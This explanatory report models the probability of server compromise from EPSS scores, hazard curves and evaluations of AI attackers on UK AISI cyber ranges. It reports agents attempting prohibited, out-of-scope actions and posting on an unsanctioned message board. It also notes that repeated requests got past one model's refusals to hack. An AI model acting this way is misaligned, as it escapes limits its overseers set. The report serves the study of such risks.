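An EPSS score of 0.9 means that someone will very probably try to exploit the flaw somewhere a sensor can see, but the chance that they try it on a particular machine may be tiny. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study of several years of EPSS data, found that half of all exploited flaws were never targeted in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% were targeted in more than 10%. If attempts to exploit a flaw with a score of 0.9 reach one organisation in 5,000,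 the average organisation's chance of seeing an attempt is about 0.02%. An organisation that runs the flawed software faces a higher chance, but not necessarily one close to 0.9.

FIRST says EPSS scores take no account of an organisation's environment or defences. To turn a score into a probability of compromise, the forecaster therefore has to multiply it by the chance that the attacks reach this machine and by the chance that they succeed there. FIRST also says users can combine scores to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of the flaws present on a laptop or in a whole office, but the result is still the chance that someone tries one of those flaws on some machine, not necessarily one of these.

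Shaffer and Voicu offer the most detailed published method for adapting the scores to one organisation. For each flaw on a machine, they reduce the EPSS score $s$ according to the defences that stand in the way:

$$s' = s \times (1 - c),$$

where $c$ is the effectiveness of the defence, meaning the share of exploitation it prevents. A network firewall gets credit only against flaws that attackers can reach over a network, and a defence on the machine itself only against flaws that need local or physical access. If several defences apply, their factors multiply, on the assumption that each works independently of the others.

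The estimate of $c$ starts from a survey of experts or from the assumption that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Evidence then updates it. If the clinic starts from that assumption and its firewall blocks 10 of 20 test attacks, the estimate becomes $(1+10)/(2+20)$, or 50%. Shaffer and Voicu warn against relying on the firewall's own logs as evidence, because a firewall that stops 70% of attacks and doesn't detect the other 30% will look almost completely successful in its logs.

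Shaffer and Voicu's formula assumes that a defence blocks either every attack in the 30 days or none of them, however many attacks the score represents. If the defence instead faces each attack separately, the remaining probability of exploitation is $1-(1-s)^{1-c}$, where $s$ is the score and $c$ is the defence's effectiveness. For a score of 0.9 and an effectiveness of 80%, this gives 37% instead of 18%. Shaffer and Voicu acknowledge that their simpler version can understate the risk.

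A bigger problem is that the method has no factor for whether an attack reaches the machine. If a machine has no defences, the method uses the EPSS score as its probability of exploitation, which treats an attempt anywhere in the world as an attempt on that machine. Using synthetic data for about 3,000 machines, Shaffer and Voicu calculate that updating the Chrome browser on 1,240 of them would remove a hazard of 14.02 a day. Taken literally, this means that without the update the organisation could expect 14 successful attacks a day through Chrome, and each of those 1,240 machines would have a 29% chance of being compromised that way within a month. Real scores would produce the same problem, because the method counts one worldwide probability again for every machine. Shaffer and Voicu say they made only limited progress in connecting global probabilities to local incidents.

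To test whether the method's ranking of repairs is stable, the study varied the effectiveness of five defences within its uncertainty in 1,000 simulation runs. The top five repairs stayed the same as long as the estimates of effectiveness rested on a moderate amount of evidence. This supports using the method to decide what to fix first, but it does not show whether the probabilities are accurate, because the ranking would be identical if every hazard were a hundred times too high. The study did not compare the method's output with real intrusions.

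### One server with three flaws

Suppose the clinic's server has three newly published flaws that attackers can reach over the internet, and nobody patches them for 90 days. Flaws A and B are in the same web software and each have an EPSS score of 0.20, while flaw C is in a remote-access program and has a score of 0.05. (The scores are invented.) A firewall that is 50% effective halves these, giving adjusted scores of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.025.

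Converting each to a constant daily hazard gives 0.00351 for A, the same for B, and 0.00084 for C. Shaffer and Voicu add the hazards of all the flaws on a machine, which makes 0.00787 a day here. The probabilities over 7 and 90 days are then

$$1-e^{-7 \times 0.00787} \approx 5.4\%, \qquad 1-e^{-90 \times 0.00787} \approx 51\%.$$

The Weibull version uses a hazard that falls over time, with a shape value of 0.605. A flaw's cumulative hazard over its first $T$ days is then $(T/30)^{0.605}$ times its 30-day hazard. This multiplier is 0.41 for a week and 1.94 for 90 days, compared with 0.23 and 3 under a constant hazard, so the estimated risk is higher for a week and lower for 90 days.

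Adding the hazards assumes that attacks on the three flaws are independent. This is doubtful for A and B, since an attacker targeting that web software could use either, and one upgrade may remove both. Shaffer and Voicu illustrate the possible error with 15 flaws in one web framework, each with a probability of 0.02. The combined probability is 26% if the flaws are treated as independent, but 2% if the framework counts as a single unit. As a future improvement, they suggest using only the highest score in each component, which would mean dropping B from the calculation for the clinic's server.

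| Calculation for the clinic's server | 7 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, all flaws independent | 5.4% | 51% |
| Weibull hazard, all flaws independent | 9.3% | 37% |
| Constant hazard, A and B counted as one | 3.0% | 32% |
| Constant hazard, all flaws independent, 1% chance that attacks on a flaw reach this server | 0.05% | 0.7% |

The 1% in the last row is a guess, and it lowers the answer by a factor of about 75 to 100, whereas the choice of hazard curve and the grouping of the flaws each change it by less than a factor of two. Neither EPSS nor the local hazard model provides this percentage, so the clinic would have to get it from its own attack records or those of similar organisations.

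The 90-day column also shares a weakness with the LEV formula, in that it treats each month as independent, though attackers who use a flaw one month will often use it the next. If attackers are either active throughout or not at all, the 90-day chance stays close to the first calculation's 30-day figure of 21%, and the 7-day chance could be nearly as high.

The Weibull version also appears to contain a mistake that affects older flaws. It treats today's EPSS score as the chance of exploitation in the first 30 days after publication, then uses a later part of the fitted curve for a flaw that has been public for some time. But today's score is a forecast for the next 30 days, and Mell and Spring's examples show that scores already tend to fall as flaws age. The formula therefore discounts for age twice, so a six-month-old flaw with a score of 0.10 today gets about a 3% chance of exploitation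 in the next 30 days instead of 10%.

### How soon attackers act

The longer attackers take to exploit a flaw, the more of this risk the clinic can avoid by patching quickly. To fit their curve, Shaffer and Voicu compared the date each flaw entered the CISA catalogue with the date the US National Vulnerability Database published it. Of 1,624 flaws, 131 entered the catalogue before publication, 131 on the same day and 1,362 later. So for at least 16% of the flaws, patching on the day of publication would have been too late to prevent the first known attacks.

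The true share is probably higher, since CISA can list a flaw only after somebody has noticed the exploitation. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 22.4% of the flaws had no EPSS score before CISA listed them, which also suggests a higher share. Both percentages apply only to flaws that attackers exploited. Most flaws are never exploited, so neither percentage is the chance that a newly published flaw is already under attack.

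The same limitation applies to the shape value of 0.605, which comes from the 1,362 later entries. Shaffer and Voicu recommend trying values from 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.5, the hazard on day 90 is about a tenth of the hazard on day 1. But a hazard that falls across a whole catalogue need not fall for each flaw in it, for the same reason that Holm's malware data could not show how the hazard of a single computer changes. Attackers also keep using old flaws, and Mell and Spring cite a finding that 66% of exploits attack flaws at least five years old.

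### Routes that have no score

An unreported zero-day has no CVE number, so EPSS can't score it. EPSS also doesn't score a stolen administrator password or a database accidentally left open to the internet. Shaffer and Voicu propose giving each such route its own hazard and adding it to the total, but they leave this to future work. These routes could easily make up most of the total hazard. If stolen passwords alone contribute a hazard of 0.05 a year, the clinic's server has a 1.2% chance of compromise within 90 days even with no known flaws, which is more than the 0.7% in the last row of the table.

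The list of flaws also changes during the window. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, by Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, treats unpatched flaws as a queue that grows with new discoveries and shrinks with repairs. Discoveries come in bursts, and the staff can handle only so many at a time. A 90-day forecast from today's list leaves out every flaw that will be published next month and keeps counting flaws after the clinic has patched them. At the average repair rate that Mell and Spring cite, 16% a month, about 59% of today's flaws would remain after three months.

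New flaws are also being published faster. Shaffer and Voicu report that more than 48,000 were published in 2025, and that FIRST raised its median forecast for 2026 from 59,427 to 65,632 after a busy start to the year. They list AI-assisted discovery and the growing number of organisations that can issue CVE numbers among the main causes.

### Whether the scores hold when AI writes the exploits

EPSS learns from the past behaviour of attackers, who for most of its history had to write exploits themselves or find someone else's. Published exploit code is therefore an important sign that a flaw will be exploited. *FORGE* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that tries out exploits, objects that EPSS checks whether such code exists but not whether it works.

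AI could make public exploit code a less reliable clue in two ways. If an attacker's model can write a working exploit from the description of a flaw, EPSS would score some dangerous flaws too low because no public code exists for them. If other people use AI to publish large amounts of exploit code that doesn't work, EPSS would score some harmless flaws too high. Retraining should eventually correct both errors, because EPSS learns from the attacks that sensors record. But it trains on 12 months of data, so a change in attackers' methods that began last month would have little influence at first.

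There is little evidence yet on whether this is happening. Empirical Security says version 3 lost accuracy "slowly and just slightly" over its two years, but doesn't say whether AI contributed. In a press release about version 5, Empirical Security (2026) says it trained the model partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind", a reference to an Anthropic model that the company expects to lead to the discovery of a large number of new flaws. The launch announcement describes a better classifier for published exploit code, which may help with code that doesn't work, but it reports no separate results for exploits written by AI.

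The improvement from 0.514 to 0.633 can't settle the question either, because it measures ranking. Suppose AI doubled the chance of exploitation for every flaw with a low score. The order of those flaws would not change, but a flaw scored at 0.05 would have a true probability of 0.10. Only a calibration check on recent attacks would reveal the error. In the meantime, a forecaster who expects AI to increase exploitation could multiply the hazards by a stated factor and give a range for that factor. On the clinic's server, doubling all three hazards would raise the result of the first calculation from 5.4% to 10.4% over 7 days, and from 51% to 76% over 90 days.

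## What do tests of AI attackers show about the chance of success within a given effort?

The clinic's forecaster assumed that each attack on the server would succeed 0.5% of the time. Testers can measure this rate by running an AI attacker against their own network, with a set goal and budget, and counting how often it succeeds. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with short exercises in single skills, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in one program. In the spring of 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But a real attack can involve dozens of steps across several machines, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attackers.

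### How often the models got through

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model gets 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). A second test, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. In both tests, the attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it.

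AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Shortly before, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had reported that no model could finish Cooling Tower, so a forecast about Mythos Preview needs to specify the checkpoint.

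Six successes in ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success probability, which could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88%. A standard way to find this range is to exclude probabilities that would make the observed count surprising. If the true probability were below 26%, six or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above 88%, six or fewer would be equally rare.

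| Range and model | Runs solved | 95% interval for the success probability |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |

These results don't establish that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at The Last Ones. If the two were equally good and had nine successes between them, they would still differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time.

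The last two rows of the table come from a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes it as having stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the attacker had to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research part of the network. Both of OpenAI's Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

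The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a description of the models' abilities, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human operator might all improve the results. But 74% is not a lower limit on the chance of compromising the clinic's server, because several features of the test made the attack easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was off, and the software lacked patches from September onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The clinic's attackers would start with access only to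 the public internet, so they would first have to break in from there, which Zero Energy didn't require.

The intervals in the table also reflect only the variation between repeated runs on one network. They would be just as narrow if AISI had happened to build an unusually easy network. To learn how success varies between targets, a tester has to try many of them. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, tested models on 226 challenges involving current commercial software and hardware, none with a planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra failed every challenge in the hardest of the four groups, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. GPT-6 Astra also did better on the "Hard" challenges (39%) than on the "Medium" ones (30%), so the testers did not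 reliably predict which challenges would be harder for the model.

Irregular's 38% is the share of targets that the model broke. The published results don't give the number of attempts at each challenge, so they can't be used to calculate the chance that one attempt succeeds. The challenges also aren't a random sample of the world's computers. The results do show that the model can find zero-days in ordinary products. One was in a widely used database system and let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. A single discovery like that would let an attacker break into every exposed server running that database at once, which would matter to an insurer covering 100 clinics.

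### How testers fit a time horizon

Another way to summarise many tests is to ask how long a task can be before the model usually fails. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. As Zhao (2026) explains in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of the time a human needs. If $L$ is the human time for a task, the fitted chance of success is

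$$Q(L) = \frac{1}{1+(L/H)^{\beta}},$$

where $H$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $Q$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $H \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a 50% horizon of 3 hours has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes, and it succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than about 2 minutes.

Two groups have applied the method to hacking. AISI uses its suite of about 95 short exercises. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and worked with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

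| | AISI | Lyptus Research |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate that defines the horizon | 80% | 50% |
| Token limit per task | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Example of a level | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | About 3 hours (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months since late 2024, as estimated in February 2026 | 5.7 months since 2024; 9.8 months since 2019 |

The doubling times are fairly close, given how much the methods differ. In November 2025, AISI's estimate was still 8 months. Its newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out well above the trend line. AISI says it doesn't know whether they are the start of a faster trend.

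The levels are much less comparable. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an earlier version of the Lyptus work, from June 2025, which used five benchmarks and estimated a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models. Reaching 3 hours with models released by February 2026 would take almost five doublings, or one about every seven weeks, which is much faster than either study's own trend. Most of the jump probably comes from differences in tasks and methods.

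AISI's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure what the models can do. Only six would take a human eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the token limit. With almost no failures, the results barely constrain where a fitted curve of success rate against task length falls, so the horizon could be 15 hours or 150.

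### What a larger budget buys

AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit because without it the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the results understate what an attacker with more money could do. AISI allows 40 times as many tokens on its ranges and expects that performance would improve further with even more, especially for recent models.

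When Lyptus raised the token budget on its own tasks from 2 million to 10 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, says that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. If the original successes stayed in the count, some of the rise may come from giving the model a second try. If the extra tokens had no effect and the tries were independent, then with $\beta = 1$ the second try alone would raise the horizon from 3.1 to about 7.5 hours. That is an extreme case, because a model that has failed a task once is likely to fail it again. Rerunning every task would separate the effect of the extra tokens from that of the second try.

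Tokens are also a poor measure of what an attack costs. AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run of Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens and cost $168. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download, would cost $1.19, so an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. Those 71 tries could make up for failures caused by bad luck, but not for the lack of an ability that the attack needs.

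### Why a time horizon is not a time to compromise

The 10 hours in a 10-hour time horizon are the time a skilled person would need for the task, not the time the model takes. The model may finish the same task in 20 minutes or two days, and its time horizon would be the same. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. Both models succeeded in every completed run, so a measure based only on success would rate them equal, although GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast.

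To use a horizon for the clinic's server, the forecaster would first have to know how long a human expert would need to break into it. McQueen's model is meant to estimate this time, but McQueen and colleagues had not validated its results. Suppose the answer is 40 hours. With $\beta = 1$, the curve gives a 7% chance of success for a horizon of 3.1 hours and 21% for a horizon of 10.5 hours. These are chances for one attempt with a particular token budget, and they don't measure whether anyone will attack the server or on which day it would be compromised.

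Both figures also extrapolate far beyond the tasks that the testers used. Every exercise in AISI's suite contains a weakness to find, but a well-maintained server may have none that the attacker could find with reasonable effort. In that case, there is no human time to put into the formula.

### Does an agent become less likely to fail as it goes on?

The shape of the curve matters most for long tasks, where the testers have the least data. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. This hazard is different from the one in the clinic's formula. It is the rate at which the attacker fails as the task gets longer, while the clinic's hazard is the rate at which the target falls as the calendar advances. Under Ord's proposal the agent has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does:

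$$Q(L) = 2^{-L/H}.$$

With a 3-hour horizon, this gives a 0.1% chance of success on a 30-hour task. METR's logistic curve with $\beta = 1$ gives 9%, about 90 times as high.

According to Zhao, later analysts fitted Weibull curves and found shape values below 1, which means the failure rate falls during a task. Fergus Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026 Ord revised his view and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If he is right, an AI attacker that has finished the first half of a break-in is more likely to finish the second half than it was to finish the first.

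Zhao argues that a horizon curve does not justify this conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Differences in exposure between computers likewise prevented Holm's malware data from revealing the hazard of a single computer. If the failure rate is constant within each task but varies between tasks, following an exponential distribution with mean $1/H$, averaging over the tasks gives a success rate of $1/(1+L/H)$, which is METR's curve with $\beta = 1$. So a curve that seems to show declining failure rates can come from tasks in which the rate never changes. Zhao also simulated constant failure rates with a different spread of difficulty and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The shape value was 0.53, lower than any that Hamilton found for leading models.

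Zhao generalizes the argument by giving each task a difficulty $Z$ and a success probability of $\exp(-Z(L/s)^k)$, where $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate rises within a task if $k$ is above 1, stays constant if $k$ is 1, and falls if $k$ is below 1. A logistic curve with slope $\beta$ is compatible with any $k \geq \beta$. A measured slope of 0.8 is therefore consistent with a falling, constant or rising failure rate, and more tasks of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

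Running the same task twice does help. If the two runs are independent once the task is fixed, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance that one does:

$$e^{-2Z(L/s)^k} = e^{-Z(2^{1/k}L/s)^k}.$$

The right-hand side is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task of the same difficulty that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. This holds for every $Z$, so it also holds for the average over all tasks. If failure rates are constant ($k = 1$), the model succeeds twice in a row on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks. If $k$ is 2, it succeeds twice in a row on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on 1.4-hour tasks. A tester can therefore estimate $k$ from the ratio of the task lengths at which the two success rates are equal.

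Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model showed a clearly falling failure rate in either. In the first release, the results pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. The evidence was weaker in the second release, where the same comparison was possible for five leading models and pointed to a rising rate for three. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks on which humans had been timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

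The mathematical point is more secure than the finding about the models. Anyone can check the identity for repeated runs in a few lines, which is useful because Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation. The finding depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. Runs of a task might fail together for a shared reason, such as a fault in the test equipment, which would make $k$ look too high. A $k$ above 1 could also mean either that errors build up as an agent works or that longer tasks are harder for AI than the time humans take on them suggests. Zhao says that separating these two explanations would take experiments that stop the same task at several lengths. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so the estimates of $k$ may not carry over to hacking.

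A horizon curve doesn't justify raising the odds of success for an attacker who is halfway through. To raise them, a forecaster would need data from runs that had reached the halfway point.

### When the next attempt is not a fresh draw

The clinic's yearly figure of 9.5%, from 20 attempts at 0.5% each, assumes that each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success. But the average would also be 0.5% if one server in 200 had a flaw that the AI attacker always finds and the other 199 had none that it can use. Twenty attempts on a server would then be no more likely to succeed than one, and the yearly chance would be about 0.5%. Running the attacker once against each of many servers would give the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires repeated runs against the same server.

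Most real cases probably lie between these two. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt on a given server succeeds, and suppose $p$ follows a beta distribution across servers. A single number, the correlation between two attempts on the same server, then measures how strongly such attempts depend on each other.

| Correlation between attempts on one server | Chance of compromise in 20 attempts |
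|---|---|
| 0 (every attempt is a fresh draw) | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% |
| 1 (a server always falls or never does) | 0.5% |

Dependence between attempts can only lower the chance of success here, because the average per-attempt probability is fixed and the successes are concentrated on the same few servers. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to detect in a small test, removes almost half of the risk.

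AI tests suggest that the outcomes of repeated runs are often highly correlated. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, in which the model either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Similarly, on AISI's longest exercises and Zero Energy, each model succeeds in nearly all of its runs or almost none.

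In other tests, results varied between runs. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in some runs and failed in others on the same network. If each run on that network independently has a 30% chance of success, three runs would give a 66% chance of at least one success. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios. The model solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The average would have been 90% if the model had either always succeeded or always failed at each scenario.

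The correlation between attempts probably depends on why they fail. A model that misses a clue in one run may notice it in the next. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to carry out a hacking task, but that a few repeat requests got past these refusals. If a server has no flaw that the model can exploit, however, every attempt will fail for that reason. Attempts become less alike when the attacker changes something, such as the model or the tools, or when the clinic installs new software.

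When attempts are correlated, a failed attack also lowers the estimated chance that the next one will succeed. Suppose the clinic hires testers who run the AI attacker against its server 20 times without success. If the attempts are independent and each has a known 0.5% chance of success, the estimate for the next attempt stays at 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.1, it drops to about 0.16%. With a correlation of 1, a single failure would show that this attacker can't break into the server in its present state.

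### What a test has to record

The published Zero Energy results give a rough idea of how GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of success grows with time and money. The fastest of its 12 runs succeeded in 5.3 hours and cost about $50. Headlines said that the model cracked the test "in five hours", but that was only the fastest run. Half of the runs had succeeded by 15.4 hours.

These two points are weak evidence that the hazard of compromise starts low. If the hazard were constant, with a median time to compromise of 15.4 hours, the chance that none of 12 runs finished in the first 5.3 hours would be about 6%. A low initial hazard would make sense if some of the work takes several hours however well it goes. If the hazard does start low, assuming a constant hazard would overstate the chance of success in the first hour or two.

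Speed also depends on how many copies the attacker runs. Someone who started 12 copies of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy at once and stopped them all at the first success might get in after about 5 hours for roughly $600, instead of 15 hours for $168 with one copy. Running 12 copies could save time because all of them can solve Zero Energy and their finishing times differ. Against a target the model can't break, the extra copies would only add to the cost.

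Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved all 11 runs that went to completion, and that an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. Counting the twelfth run as a failure would penalize the model for the fault, but leaving it out ignores the fact that the model had not succeeded by the time the run stopped. Slow runs are also more exposed to faults, so leaving out interrupted runs makes the model look faster than it is.

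The standard way to handle runs that stop before succeeding is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which uses each run for as long as it lasted. At each success, it multiplies the fraction still unsolved by $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs still going just before. In an invented example with five runs, three succeed after 4, 9 and 20 hours, one crashes after 6, and one reaches its limit after 30 without succeeding. The fraction unsolved is 4/5 after the first success. Only three runs are still going at 9 hours, so it becomes 4/5 × 2/3, and after 20 hours it is 4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 27%. The estimated chance of success within 30 hours is 73%, compared with 60% if the crash counts as a failure. The method assumes that crashes are unrelated to how well the attack was going.

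To draw such a curve, a tester has to record the time, tokens and money each run used, and whether it ended because the attack succeeded, the run reached a limit, a fault occurred or the model gave up. Current tests measure effort in units that are hard to convert into hours. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gives each agent 500 rounds of action and tells it to use as many as possible. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) uses a reference figure of 45,000 tokens per model call, which limits each step rather than the whole attack, and does not test how a larger budget would change the results. *AgentCyberRange* does record the exact version of each model and of the software that runs it, which readers need to identify the AI attacker that the curve describes.

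The number of targets matters as much as the number of runs. If attempts on one target have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs on each of $m$ targets provide about as much information on the average success rate as

$$\frac{mn}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.5, ten runs on each of ten targets are worth about 18 independent runs, while two runs on each of 50 targets are worth 67. Two runs per target are also enough to estimate the correlation itself, which a tester can't do with one.

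Measuring small probabilities takes far larger tests than any of these. To show with 95% confidence that an AI attacker succeeds less than 0.5% of the time against servers like the clinic's, a tester would need about 600 failures in a row, each on a different server. At $168 a run, that would cost about $100,000, and probably more, because a failed run tends to use up its whole budget.

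## How much does a working defence lower the chance measured in tests?

The clinic's staff would try to stop an attack on their server, but in most tests of AI attackers, nobody defends the target. In mid-2026, AISI said its test ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's conclusion that its results don't show how the models would perform against defended company systems.

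The attacker in AISI's ranges also starts inside the network. If only 2.5% of attempts on the clinic get inside, an AI attacker that always succeeds from there, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy, would have a 2.5% chance per attempt. With 20 attempts a year, the yearly chance of compromise would be $1-e^{-20 \times 0.025}$, or 39%. The true chance would be lower if the staff sometimes catch the attacker in time.

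### A race between compromise and removal

Once the attacker is inside, the attack ends when it reaches its goal, when defenders detect and remove it, or when its budget runs out. Suppose that while the attack continues, compromise occurs at a constant rate $c$ and removal at a constant rate $d$. The chance that neither has happened by time $t$ is $e^{-(c+d)t}$, and the chance of compromise in the next short interval $dt$ is that figure times $c\,dt$. Adding this up over a budget of $T$ hours gives

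$$P = \int_0^T c\,e^{-(c+d)t}\,dt = \frac{c}{c+d}\left(1-e^{-(c+d)T}\right).$$

The fraction $c/(c+d)$ is the chance that an attacker with an unlimited budget wins the race. The term in brackets is the chance that the race has ended by time $T$.

If an attacker would need 20 hours on average to compromise the server, and defenders need 5 hours on average to remove the attacker, then $c$ is 0.05 per hour and $d$ is 0.2 per hour.

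| Attacker's budget | Chance of compromise, no defenders | Chance of compromise, with defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 5 hours | 22% | 14% |
| 10 hours | 39% | 18% |
| 20 hours | 63% | 20% |
| 100 hours | 99% | 20% |

With defenders, the chance levels off at 20%, and giving the attacker more than about 10 hours barely raises it. The attacker's speed matters much more. The two Astra models' median times on Zero Energy were 15.4 and 42.6 hours. If the models' hazards were constant, defenders who need 5 hours on average would cut the models' chances to about 18% and 7.5%.

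For the clinic, multiplying a 2.5% chance of getting in by a 20% chance of winning the race gives 0.5% per attempt, which is what the forecaster assumed at the start. The yearly chance is then 9.5% instead of 39%.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the rates are constant. If the attack has four stages that take 5 hours each on average, the mean is still 20 hours, but the attacker has only a 50% chance of finishing each stage before being removed, so its chance of finishing all four falls to 6%. If the attack always takes exactly 20 hours, the chance is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. Differences between networks raise the chance instead. If half of all networks never remove an attacker and the other half do so in 2.5 hours on average, the average removal rate is still 0.2 an hour, but the attacker's average chance is 56%.

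An attacker may also return after defenders remove it. If it returns four times and faces the same odds each time, it has a 67% chance of winning at least one of the five races. But defenders would probably close any way in that they had found, so the later races should be harder for the attacker to win.

### When the agent can also finish or give up

An AI agent that strays into an attack during some other task may complete the task or stop before it does any harm. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) treats a run as ending in whichever of three outcomes happens first: authorised completion, a safe stop (the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a person), or an effect outside the agent's permitted scope. A monitor that can shut the run down adds a fourth outcome, but one that only watches has no effect on how the run ends.

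Bouke counts attempts instead of hours. If each attempt has a chance $u$ of an unauthorised effect and a chance $h$ of ending the run in any way, the chance of an unauthorised effect within $K$ attempts is

$$\frac{u}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right],$$

which is the previous formula in discrete steps. The ratio between the endings isn't enough to determine the result. If completion and an unauthorised effect each have a 1% chance per attempt, the risk over 10 attempts is 9.1%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is 44.6%.

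When a task is impossible, a run can't end in completion, so the other endings become more likely. Using OpenAI's figures from one of its own evaluations, Bouke found that tasks no model had ever solved were about 47 times as likely as solved ones to come up on an unsanctioned message board that the agents used. This figure compares tasks, so it doesn't give a rate per attempt.

Bouke also splits $u$ into the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope and the chance that the environment lets it succeed. In one experiment Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In another, 23 of 25 runs included an attempt but only 3 succeeded. If a test reports only successes, readers can't tell whether a low rate means that the agent rarely tried or that the environment stopped it.

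To estimate these chances, a tester has to know how each run ended. A run is censored if it stops before the attacker succeeds or is removed, for example because it reached its budget limit. The Kaplan–Meier estimator can account for censored runs when there is only one possible outcome. But if the tester also treats removals as censored, it overestimates the chance of success, because it assumes that attackers the defenders removed could still have succeeded later.

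The Aalen–Johansen estimator keeps the outcomes separate. At each compromise, it takes the fraction of runs still going just before, divides it by the number of runs the tester is still observing, and adds the result to the estimated chance of compromise. Suppose six runs on a defended range end as follows.

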